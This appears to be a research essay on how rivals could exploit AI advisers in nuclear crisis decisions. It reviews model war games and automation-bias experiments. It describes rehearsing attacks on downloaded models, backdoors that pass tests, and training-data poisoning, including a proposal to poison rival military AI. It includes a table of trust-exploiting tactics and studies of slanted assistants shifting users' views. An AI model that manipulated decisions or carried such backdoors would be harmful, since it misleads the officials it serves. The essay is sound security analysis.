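If the rival's staff use a model that anyone can download, the attacker can run the same model on its own computers. It could write two versions of a realistic briefing, one with a public ultimatum and one without, and give each to the model a thousand times. That would be enough to reliably detect a shift of eight percentage points in the model's answers. Jensen and colleagues have published their scenarios and prompts, and Payne has published his code, so a government could build on existing work.

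The copy would also have to match the model's instructions, documents and tools, which Jensen and colleagues warn may make it behave differently from the base models they tested. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) shows that a single instruction can have a large effect. Touchent asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state on whether to strike an opponent that could not retaliate. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch 40% of the time. An added instruction to write out all its analysis in English raised this to 93%. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the figure was 37%.

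An attacker who did not know about such an instruction could rehearse thousands of times and still be badly wrong. The instruction would be hard to discover because it would be in the staff's own settings. Changing only the language of the prompt, while Claude still reasoned in English, had no statistically significant effect. This does not support the idea that a rival could change the advice by planting documents in another language, though Touchent did not test planted documents.

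Published results are an even poorer substitute for a rehearsal. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch at least 93% of the time in every scenario and language of Touchent's game, but chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time in Jensen's scenarios. The difference probably comes from Touchent's instructions, which told the model that its leaders expected to win and that a launch would win immediately without retaliation.

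The attacker's results may also go out of date. Touchent notes that companies can change the models they sell online without notice. A model that a military has downloaded to a classified network stays the same until someone replaces it. This makes it safer from outside interference, but an attacker's rehearsals also remain valid for longer.

### Why an erratic adviser is hard to steer

An inconsistent adviser is dangerous to the state that uses it, because the advice may depend on chance, but it is also difficult for an attacker to manipulate reliably. DeepSeek gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the escalation prompts, so even an attacker who had found the ideal wording could still get the opposite of the answer it wanted in a real crisis.

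To steer a rival's decisions, an attacker needs an AI adviser whose answers are stable until the attacker changes something and then shift reliably in one direction. GPT-5.2's answers in Touchent's game were easy to predict, but changing the language hardly affected them. Its response to deadlines in Payne's games seems closest to what an attacker needs, but the deadlines shifted it towards nuclear use, which an attacker trying to avoid retaliation would not want.

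Staff can reduce the randomness by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this can make steering more effective. Suppose a model advises waiting 40% of the time, and a rival's carefully timed statement raises this to 60%. An officer who asks once becomes 20 percentage points more likely to be told to wait. If the officer asks five times and takes the majority answer, that chance rises from 32% to 68%, a gain of 36 points. The officer would do better to look at how the five answers split, since a three-to-two split suggests the model doesn't consistently favor either option.

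Inconsistency can also hide manipulation. An analyst who is used to the model's answers changing from day to day has little reason to be suspicious when it starts recommending delay.

### Whether games predict advice

A game between models may be weak evidence of how a model would advise people. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, with no staff to question them. His rules also rewarded escalation, since the side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory. Computer Weekly pointed out that the study did not directly examine automation bias. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a separate test of models in a military crisis, cautions that its results are for comparing models and do not predict real-world behaviour or the behaviour of models fine-tuned for military use.

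Payne agrees that his scenarios are artificial and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But he argues that because armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and decision support, it is worth knowing how the models reason about escalation. He also responds to the objection that his fictional states, which resemble the Cold War superpowers, led the models to copy history. He points out that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that models given the same descriptions behaved very differently. He accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings.

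Jensen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions so they could change one thing at a time, as researchers do when they survey people about nuclear use. They say the format was not meant to reproduce how people use these models. To see what it left out, they repeated some of the questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. They had no human answers for comparison, and they want future studies to collect some and to test whether the models' tendencies change what people decide.

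In Lamparth and colleagues' study, human experts and models played separately, so no expert received a model's advice. A direct test of exploitation would need two human teams. The first would control some of the documents that a model reads and could practise on a copy of the model, and the second would make decisions with the model's help. Researchers could then count how often the second team's decisions moved in the direction the first team had chosen in advance.

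## Experiments on how people use AI advice

No published experiment appears to have set two human teams against each other in this way. But researchers have given people wrong or slanted advice from a machine and recorded what they did with it. The results are evidence about the last two steps of a successful attack, belief and decision.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They preregistered their hypotheses. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft. They had seven or ten seconds for each and could not see the whole aircraft clearly.

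In most rounds a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the team member was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its opinion was right.

People who knew a little about AI were most likely to follow its advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored participants on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Those with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that people who know more have learned when to check it.

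Some switches were correct, because the advice was right about half the time. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking such advice. The 20%, 25% and 16% therefore measure how readily people followed the AI more than how often it misled them.

Confidence in their own ability made people harder to sway. Participants who got every practice answer wrong switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every practice answer right. This suggests an attacker would do better to target questions the staff cannot judge for themselves, such as an opponent's intentions.

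Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

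The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when they looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets also took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. They were better at the task, answering 77% of practice questions correctly against 52% for the public. The difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores.

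Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. They conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not reduce algorithm aversion. But the rates are probably inflated. The researchers write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which makes about 519 trials. Advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict the first answer only about half the time, so the total should have been closer to 260, but the published total is 516.

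The count therefore seems to include cadets who were already right, got matching advice from the AI and had no reason to switch. If cadets did as well in these rounds as in practice, about 200 of the 229 "rejections" would be of this kind. The finding about automation bias is more reliable, because cadets who were right more often had more correct answers that wrong advice could lead them to change, yet they still followed it less.

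Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in training, but treated an AI and a human analyst almost the same. Kahn and colleagues take this attention to testing as a sign of good judgement, and in ordinary use it would be. But a model with a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted could pass a military's tests, and passing would make officers trust it more.

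The experiment also leaves out much of what matters for false reassurance. Kahn and colleagues could detect people acting on wrong advice, but not people failing to act because a system gave no warning. An officer might, for example, see a faint signal and ignore it because no alarm has sounded. Their analysis also combines mistaking an enemy for a friend with mistaking a friend for an enemy, and only the first resembles false reassurance.

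### A false warning from a trusted machine

An undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a situation much closer to a nuclear decision. It is student work with a small sample, so its results are only suggestive. The author put 113 people in a position like that of Petrov, the Soviet officer who disbelieved a satellite warning in 1983. Each participant faced five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 early-warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first.

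One group saw only the indicators. Two other groups also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, although the author had manipulated it. One of these groups received consistently reasonable assessments, while the other received one estimate that was far too high, in a low-risk crisis. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched.

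In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people who had seen only good assessments from the AI, 31.4% launched the strike, compared with 8.8% of the group without AI and 9.1% of the group that had seen the AI fail.

The groups averaged fewer than 40 people, so the difference amounts to eight or nine participants. About 68% of the sample said they had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so people may have been deferring to advice in general rather than to a machine in particular.

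The thesis is unusual in measuring both belief and decision. Participants' estimates of the chance of an attack correctly predicted whether they would launch 89.2% of the time, and they tended to launch when their estimate was above about 61%. An attacker who could change these estimates would therefore usually have changed the participants' decisions. Some of the 89.2% accuracy is easy to achieve, however, because most people did not launch in most crises.

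A single bad failure was enough to remove the AI's influence, and the author suggests that staff experience simulated failures in training. This could protect them against a false alarm. The thesis did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would dismiss a correct warning. Training that showed staff only false alarms might make that more likely.

The author also gave the task to two older language models, ten times in each condition. Without the AI assessment, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. When the assessment came from an AI that had been reliable so far, GPT-4 launched in four of ten runs and GPT-3.5 in nine. This fits Shanahan's worry that an error in one system can pass into the next.

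### Specialists who distrusted the machine

Participants in a tabletop exercise by the Institute for Security and Technology were much more sceptical. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which specialists in nuclear command, AI and conflict played national security advisers to a leader during a crisis involving four invented countries.

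The exercise introduced AI in stages. Players first considered adding it to their nuclear command system, then saw an adversary match or outdo them. Next, AI merged their data into a single stream that fed a decision-support program. An adversary then attacked this program. In the last round, the players considered AI tools for choosing targets.

Players had more confidence in human sources than in machines and gave less weight to what the AI told them. Some said that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human intelligence report, but not how far to trust an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate how accurate human intelligence reports are. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure how large this difference in trust was, and they recommend measuring it.

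Data poisoning was one of the players' main fears. They kept asking how they could know it had not already happened, especially when everything depended on one system that merged several streams of data. Some suggested going back to the last data they trusted, though they were unsure whether this was technically possible. The players also worried that leaders would distrust the system when it was right and trust it when it was wrong.

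Even so, the players were willing to leave the AI switched on during the crisis. Some wanted to use the crisis to measure its accuracy without relying on its advice. That may be difficult, because a general who has seen a forecast of a 70% chance of attack cannot easily ignore it, even if it is labeled as a test.

These players may have been more alert to poisoning than real officials would be. Wehsener and colleagues say that the AI researchers among them knew what to ask, and that decision-makers with little technical background would probably have produced very different results. The policy specialists distrusted systems they found hard to understand, but they could not tell whether those systems were technically realistic.

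Wehsener and colleagues' exercise was also not designed to isolate causes. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, distinguishes it from experimental wargaming, in which researchers run a simplified game dozens or hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, such as whether players have an AI adviser. Wehsener and colleagues can report what the players feared, but not how much an attack on the AI changed their decisions.

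The European Leadership Network, a group of former, serving and future European leaders, held a workshop in which each group of participants played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The participants included former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026, *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*). The first round had only ordinary intelligence and diplomacy, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyber disruption, and the third added warnings at points where bias might affect a decision.

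Participants trusted the AI when it supported what they already believed. One said, "It confirmed what we were already thinking." When the AI contradicted them, they were more likely to set its advice aside than to ask why it disagreed. They rarely thought to question the model's assumptions or the limits of its data. Participants noted that groups tended to follow whoever spoke most confidently.

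Pogrebna and Paul don't report the number of participants or any measurements of their decisions, and much of the report describes what participants thought real leaders would do. Every group received the bias warnings on its third attempt at the same crisis. Any improvement could have come from practice, so the workshop can't show whether the warnings worked.

If leaders do trust AI selectively, an attacker would find it easiest to strengthen a mistake they are already making. Suppose a prime minister is convinced that a rival's mobilisation is a bluff. A corrupted summary that supports this view may get little scrutiny, while an accurate report of warheads leaving storage meets many objections. It would be harder to reassure a government that expected the worst, and participants thought that leaders in a nuclear crisis often would expect it. They said that leaders tend to assume a rival's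 peaceful gestures are deceptive, and to fear missing a real attack more than reacting to a false one.

### Assistants with a hidden bias

An attacker who wanted to influence a slow crisis could slant an assistant's answers without making it issue a false warning. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested similarly slanted answers on 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant talked to either a neutral version of GPT-3.5 or one instructed to favour liberal or conservative views. Nobody told them that the model might be biased until the experiment was over.

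In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. On average, participants changed their budgets most when the model's politics were opposed to their own.

| Service | Democrats using the conservative model | Republicans using the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 points | −6.6 points |
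| Education | −5.7 points | +5.0 points |
| Veterans | +5.5 points | −1.8 points |
| Welfare | −2.7 points | +3.4 points |

The points are percentage points of the budget. People who used the neutral model also revised their budgets, so some change would have happened anyway. Four of the eight changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group: education and veterans among Democrats, and public safety and education among Republicans.

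In a second task, participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics before and after asking the model about them. The conservative model made Democrats more favourable to conservative positions, and the liberal model made Republicans less favourable to them. The liberal model did not increase support for liberal positions any more than the neutral model did. Fisher and colleagues think this was because the neutral model had already moved people in that direction.

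In the opinion task, people mostly used the model to look up information, and about 81% began by asking what the topic was. In the budget task, 48% asked for the model's opinion. Both uses resemble ordinary staff work, in which an analyst might ask what is known about a rival's new missile and then which response looks best. A biased model can influence the analyst's view when it answers the first question, before it gives any advice.

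Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. Participants who noticed it moved about as far as those who did not, while those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. These are only correlations, because Fisher and colleagues did not randomly assign people to notice the bias or know about AI. They also did not warn participants in advance. A proper test would warn a random half of the participants and compare how far the two halves moved.

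More recent models can be highly persuasive when used to change someone's mind. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at AISI, Oxford and other institutions analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a British policy, AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

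That limit matters in a crisis because a president briefed aloud by a general gets information at the speed a person talks, and would not be exchanging long messages with a chatbot. The president's staff could exchange such messages for weeks before the briefing. But the staff are experts, and AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

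A change in opinion affects a decision only if it crosses the threshold for acting differently. Suppose a leader will retaliate before any warhead lands only if they think the chance of a real attack is above 61%, roughly the level at which people in the student thesis launched. A corrupted adviser that lowers the leader's estimate by 13 points, a figure chosen for illustration, would prevent retaliation if the estimate had been 70%, because it would fall to 57%, but would make no difference if it had been 95%. Slanted advice is therefore most useful to an attacker when the other evidence is ambiguous.

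### How an attacker could use trust and distrust

The experiments had seemingly conflicting results on whether people trust machines too much, perhaps because the participants had different reasons to trust them. Volunteers in the student thesis, who had seen the AI get four crises right, deferred to it when it contradicted the evidence in front of them. Specialists in the tabletop exercise discounted their AI's advice, but they were assessing imaginary systems that had no track record and that they expected someone to attack.

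A system's record seems to strongly affect how people use its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A highly accurate warning system could therefore leave its users less prepared for its rare errors.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, errors by the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification functions contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that standard practice favoured the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft,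 but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

An attacker could use either tendency:

| Situation | Likely effect on trust | How an attacker could use it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has been right many times | People check it less | Keep a corrupted system accurate until the crisis |
| The AI has recently made an obvious error | People discount it | Cause an error shortly before a real warning |
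| Staff cannot judge the evidence themselves | People rely on the AI more | Corrupt forecasts and political assessments |
| The AI agrees with what the leader thinks | People accept it readily | Strengthen a mistake the leader is already making |
| Staff suspect that someone has poisoned the data | People doubt even correct output | Spread evidence of a break-in, real or invented |

The last tactic needs no access to the system, since suspicion alone can make a true alarm less useful. The table's first two tactics conflict, because officers must trust the system to believe a false all-clear but distrust it to dismiss a true alarm. Any visible error or rumour of a break-in would damage the trust that the false all-clear depends on. An attacker has to choose between the two tactics before the crisis, without being able to measure how much the rival's officers trust their software.

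A state exploiting a rival's reliance on AI advisors could also misjudge how the rival's decision-makers will react when they doubt the advice. When the specialists in the tabletop exercise suspected data poisoning, they wanted to verify the information and return to older data. In a slow crisis, doing so would take time but might also expose the corruption.

### From volunteers to a head of state

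None of these experiments shows how often a leader would follow corrupted advice in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn chose an aircraft identification task partly because fairly junior military personnel do that work, not "elites working in the White House". Their results and the West Point results are more relevant to an officer looking at a warning display than to the president. Even for the officer, the evidence is imperfect, because a 22-year-old cadet may respond differently from a colonel with twenty years' experience.

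Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to defer to AI. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people grew more cautious about algorithms as decisions became more important. A leader deciding whether to kill millions of people would probably look for reasons to doubt a machine that recommended it. But stress and heavy mental workload tend to make people rely more on automation, and participants in an online survey feel little of either. Researchers cannot measure either effect when national survival is at stake, because they cannot create that situation in an experiment.

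The time limits were also unrealistic. Participants had seconds to identify an aircraft and less than two minutes for each of the thesis's crises. A president would probably have longer, even when deciding whether to launch on warning. More time helps people check advice only if they have something to check it against. People in a real command centre could call a radar station, which no participant in the aircraft experiments or the thesis could do.

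Most participants also decided alone, whereas a leader has advisers. A single sceptic among them who asks to see the radar data could stop a false report. But the workshop participants had often seen people in groups defer to the most senior or confident person in the room. If that person has accepted the corrupted advice, the group may make the error harder to correct. Kahn and colleagues suggest experiments with teams, which could test how often a sceptic stops the error and how often the group defers.

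Finally, participants in all of these studies knew, or could have been told, that they were dealing with a machine. Fisher's participants knew they were using AI but not that it was biased. Shanahan warned that leaders may not even know they are using AI. If leaders trust human sources more, as the players in the tabletop exercise did, an analyst's signature could make a corrupted summary more convincing.

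## What nuclear-armed states have deployed and where it is exposed

Whether a rival could exploit these weaknesses depends on what nuclear-armed states have deployed. Official statements seldom name specific systems, and many press reports rely on unnamed officials. Much of the writing about countries other than the United States is inference.

### What US commanders have said

General Anthony Cotton, who took over STRATCOM in December 2022, said in 2024 that the command was exploring every technology that might help modernise NC3. He thought AI was needed because of growing threats, cyberattacks and an overwhelming flow of sensor data, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (2024).

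General Anthony J. Cotton told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that STRATCOM wanted AI to help it detect intruders in NC3 networks, and that Congress had ordered a pilot project to improve the networks' security (Cotton, 2025, *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton*). He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption was still incomplete.

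Detecting intruders is a sensible early use of AI, but an attacker could corrupt the detection software. If the software learns what is normal from a network's everyday traffic, it could learn to classify an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder moves slowly enough.

The official language was stronger a year later, in March 2026, when Cotton's successor said that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and helped the command analyse large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, a critic of AI in nuclear operations, quoted this in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

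The statement does not show that AI has entered missile warning or the launch process. STRATCOM has nearly 41,000 people, and its mission also covers electromagnetic warfare and long-range conventional strikes. The commander linked the change to a Pentagon initiative to create an "AI-first" workforce, which could involve office software as easily as nuclear systems.

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who wrote about AI and nuclear stability in 2024, gave a calmer assessment in a June interview with War on the Rocks (2026). They said nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work on NC3 cybersecurity continued. The Pentagon was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

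Their judgement is reassuring about the launch process but less reassuring about the advice that reaches a president. Shanahan, the retired general, expected AI to influence nuclear decisions through planning and intelligence analysis, without anyone calling it a nuclear system.

Some former officials want AI used much more widely. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He thinks AI has to be present throughout the system and would greatly improve early warning, as long as the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, added that AI could recommend targets or show a president that other weapons had already destroyed some of them. A corrupted system could discourage retaliation by falsely showing that few worthwhile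 targets remained.

### Software to recognise a missile

The best official evidence of what the Pentagon wants for missile warning is the Defense Innovation Unit's request for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026). The unit asked companies for AI software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Proposals were due on 24 September 2026, so this is a plan, not a deployed system.

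The software would issue alerts with a confidence score. Depending on the task, an analyst could review each alert, a person could supervise and step in when necessary, or the alerts could go straight to other machines. New data should appear on the screen within five seconds, and preferably two.

The request covers missile threats in general and does not say that the software would feed nuclear warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses the request alongside the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where crews have had to choose quickly which missiles to intercept. But if officers used such software to judge whether a nuclear attack was under way, it could weaken dual phenomenology, because one program would interpret both the radar and the infrared data.

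Software that also uses intelligence reports has another weakness, because a rival can write a document and let the other side intercept it more easily than it can fake a radar signal. If the software uses a planted report about a satellite launch to interpret an ambiguous track, the rival has influenced how the sensor data is interpreted without tampering with the sensor.

The Defense Innovation Unit asked for software that explains its reasoning and shows where its data came from, and it required the supplier to document the training data so that the government can evaluate it. These safeguards would help an analyst trace a suspicious alert, given enough time. But the software must also handle bursts of about five gigabytes a minute, roughly 200 times the normal flow. An attack would probably cause such a burst and leave analysts with the least time to trace alerts.

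Other projects aim to reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, cites press reporting from 2024 that Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to remove false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi does not say whether the software is now in service.

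A program that dismisses tracks would be an attractive target for an attacker seeking to cause false reassurance. If it wrongly removed 1% of real missiles (an invented figure) and its errors were independent, an attacker that launched 100 missiles could expect to hide only one. But 100 missiles of the same type on similar paths look much alike, so a weakness that hid one might hide most of them. Officers would have some protection if the software marked doubtful tracks but left them on the screen.

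Agahi suggests two further uses that would help operators but that an attacker could also exploit. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier missiles, but the rival made many of those launches and can choose what its tests reveal. Software could also check for faulty sensors, but an attacker could then hide a real missile by making the sensor that detects it look broken.

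### AI in the war with Iran

The US military used AI in a major conventional war, the 2026 war with Iran. It used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine satellite images with other intelligence and help plan attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information and that humans made the final decisions about targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Maven generated and ranked targets.

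On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, which looked into the role of AI. Most of what is known comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials on condition of anonymity.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a base. According to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

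Preparing a proposed target list had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do much of the work in minutes. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Palantir has since added tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target, and Zee News cites a source who said the tools had already found some anomalies.

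If the officials are right, AI was part of the process that led to the strike. There is no evidence that it chose the school, though some headlines go further than that. The original error was in a database. Human analysts had found it, but the correction never reached the people who needed it.

At Minab, some staff reportedly took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The experiments in which people identified aircraft could not test whether they would fail to act because a machine gave no warning. No rival caused what happened at Minab, but the case shows how one might cause something similar. A rival with access to a similar database could stop a true record from arriving, without having to insert a false one, and every later step would look normal.

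The comparison is limited because staff choosing a thousand targets in a day can give little attention to each, whereas everyone who saw a report of a nuclear attack would give it their full attention. A slow crisis is the closer parallel, since analysts process hundreds of routine reports and a leader sees only the result.

### China and Russia

Much less is known about AI in the Chinese and Russian militaries. Vaddi called the way the United States and China are each integrating AI into their militaries "a well-kept secret". Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that China and Russia increasingly rely on AI for reconnaissance and targeting. He adds that both are working on defences against data poisoning, such as checking datasets and monitoring models for unusual behaviour. He names no systems, so his claims are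 weaker evidence than a budget document or a photograph of equipment.

More is known about China's missiles. Cotton told the Senate that China had more than 600 deliverable warheads in early 2025 and would have over 1,000 by 2030, many at higher readiness. It was probably still loading missiles into 320 new silos. China would need reliable warning to launch those missiles before an attack destroyed them, so a false all-clear could leave them to be destroyed in their silos. China would probably want AI to help provide that warning, but this is only an inference.

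People often bring up Perimeter, the Soviet-era system for retaliating after an attack has killed Russia's leaders, in discussions of AI and nuclear weapons, but it is not evidence that Russia uses modern AI. An attacker that had misled the Russian president would also have to fake the signs of attack that Perimeter responds to.

Russia could one day use AI to interpret those signs, for example to tell a nuclear explosion from an earthquake. An attacker could then target the AI, but this would be extremely dangerous because some errors might cause a launch when there had been no nuclear strike.

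### The other six nuclear states

India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, France and the United Kingdom are even harder to assess. Wehsener and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the US nuclear command system is the best understood because much more information about it is public. They added that American and other nuclear command systems had used various AI techniques since the Cold War, but did not attribute particular techniques to any of these six states.

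Secrecy makes it impossible to rank nuclear-armed states by how much AI they use. A country that has announced nothing may have no AI near its nuclear forces or a lot of it.

Israel's government takes data poisoning seriously enough to pay for research on it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a long study published with Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, was part of a project supported by the country's cyber directorate and its defence ministry's research arm. This funding is not evidence about Israel's nuclear systems.

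### Poison that reaches people and machines alike

Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning differs from both hacking and propaganda. A hacker usually has to enter a protected system, and a propagandist needs people to see a message. Someone who poisons data can leave it where a developer or a search tool will collect it. The final user may see only an answer that depends on that data.

His main example of a state-linked campaign is the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked sites that has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia.

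A published article may not affect a model, because the developer may filter it out or thousands of accurate pages may outweigh it. Testers can measure the effect by asking chatbots about false claims the network has spread and counting how often the chatbots repeat them. They should also run the test with web search off, to separate what a model learned in training from what it looked up.

The result depends heavily on which claims are tested. Suppose a chatbot repeats 40% of obscure false claims, which few other sites have discussed, but only 2% of famous ones. A test with equal numbers of each would find a rate of 21%, while a test in which nine-tenths of the claims were famous would find a rate of about 6%. Two careful audits could therefore disagree about how much damage the network had done.

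The rate for obscure claims is probably more relevant to a nuclear crisis. When a rival's missile brigade moves, there may be no accurate public articles about it for several hours. A network that publishes twenty false articles in that time could provide most of what a chatbot finds. Analysts with their own satellite images would have some protection, but staff in other offices might not see those images.

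Hershkovitz also points out that human analysts and AI systems now learn from many of the same public sources. If someone has altered a Wikipedia article on a rival's nuclear doctrine, an analyst who reads it may get the same claims from a language model and mistake them for independent confirmation.

He concludes that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", and he is right that people have poisoned real systems. But his other main cases are far from nuclear decisions, and none shows a state changing another state's military decision. In 2016, users changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Tay chatbot by talking to it. The other cases involve public collections of text and images, and a study in which small changes to medical data misdirected a model for dosing warfarin.

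### Suppliers and satellite pictures

Armed forces often buy AI from companies that also have other customers. Military Times reports that Northrop Grumman is working with the AI company Camgian on missile defence, and BAE with Scale AI. If several governments bought the same component, an attacker that corrupted it once could affect all of them.

Wehsener and colleagues describe defence contractors as an easier target than the military. They mention the 2020 SolarWinds hack, in which intruders used a software company to reach its customers. They recommend that even the operators of nuclear command systems assume someone has already broken in.

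Security checks on suppliers cover only part of this risk. Foreign companies may bid for the Defense Innovation Unit's project, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* reports that suppliers must obtain a security clearance for their facilities and use staff with top-secret clearances. These requirements make it harder for a rival to place an engineer on the project, but they don't protect against poisoned web pages in the training data of a language model that the engineers built on.

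A government that cannot train a capable model has to rely on someone else's. If it uses a foreign company's online service, the company can see its questions and change the model, and the company's government may be able to demand access. Running an open model on its own computers avoids those problems, but the model may already contain a backdoor, and laboratory work suggests ordinary tests could miss it.

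Choosing a friendly supplier offers only limited protection. If Pakistani analysts used a Chinese open model because they trusted China more than India or the United States, its developers would still have trained it on the public web, where India could have planted documents without China's help.

Commercial satellite images can create a similar dependence. A state with few satellites may buy images from foreign companies whose governments could stop the sales during a crisis. A rival that knows when a commercial satellite will pass overhead can also set up a false scene, for example by parking decoy launchers in the open. But commercial images can also serve as an independent check. At Minab they showed the walls and the football pitch, and comparing them with the database would have exposed the error.

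### Proposals to poison a rival's data

Some people in the US military have openly argued for using data poisoning as a weapon. Conti wants the United States to poison the training data of Chinese and Russian military AI as a covert action, which would require the president's approval and notice to Congress. He says he speaks only for himself, and his article is not evidence that such an operation exists.

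He thinks recruiting an engineer who works for the rival would be the most effective method, but also the hardest and riskiest. Alternatively, agents could reach the data through laboratories, universities or contractors. They could introduce small errors gradually, or plant a backdoor that made a model misidentify American vehicles only during a war.

Conti says poisoning would make errors more likely but could not guarantee them, and that it would work better alongside decoys and camouflage. That may be enough in a conventional war, where it is useful to make the enemy misidentify one tank in ten, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation could not rely on errors that are only more likely.

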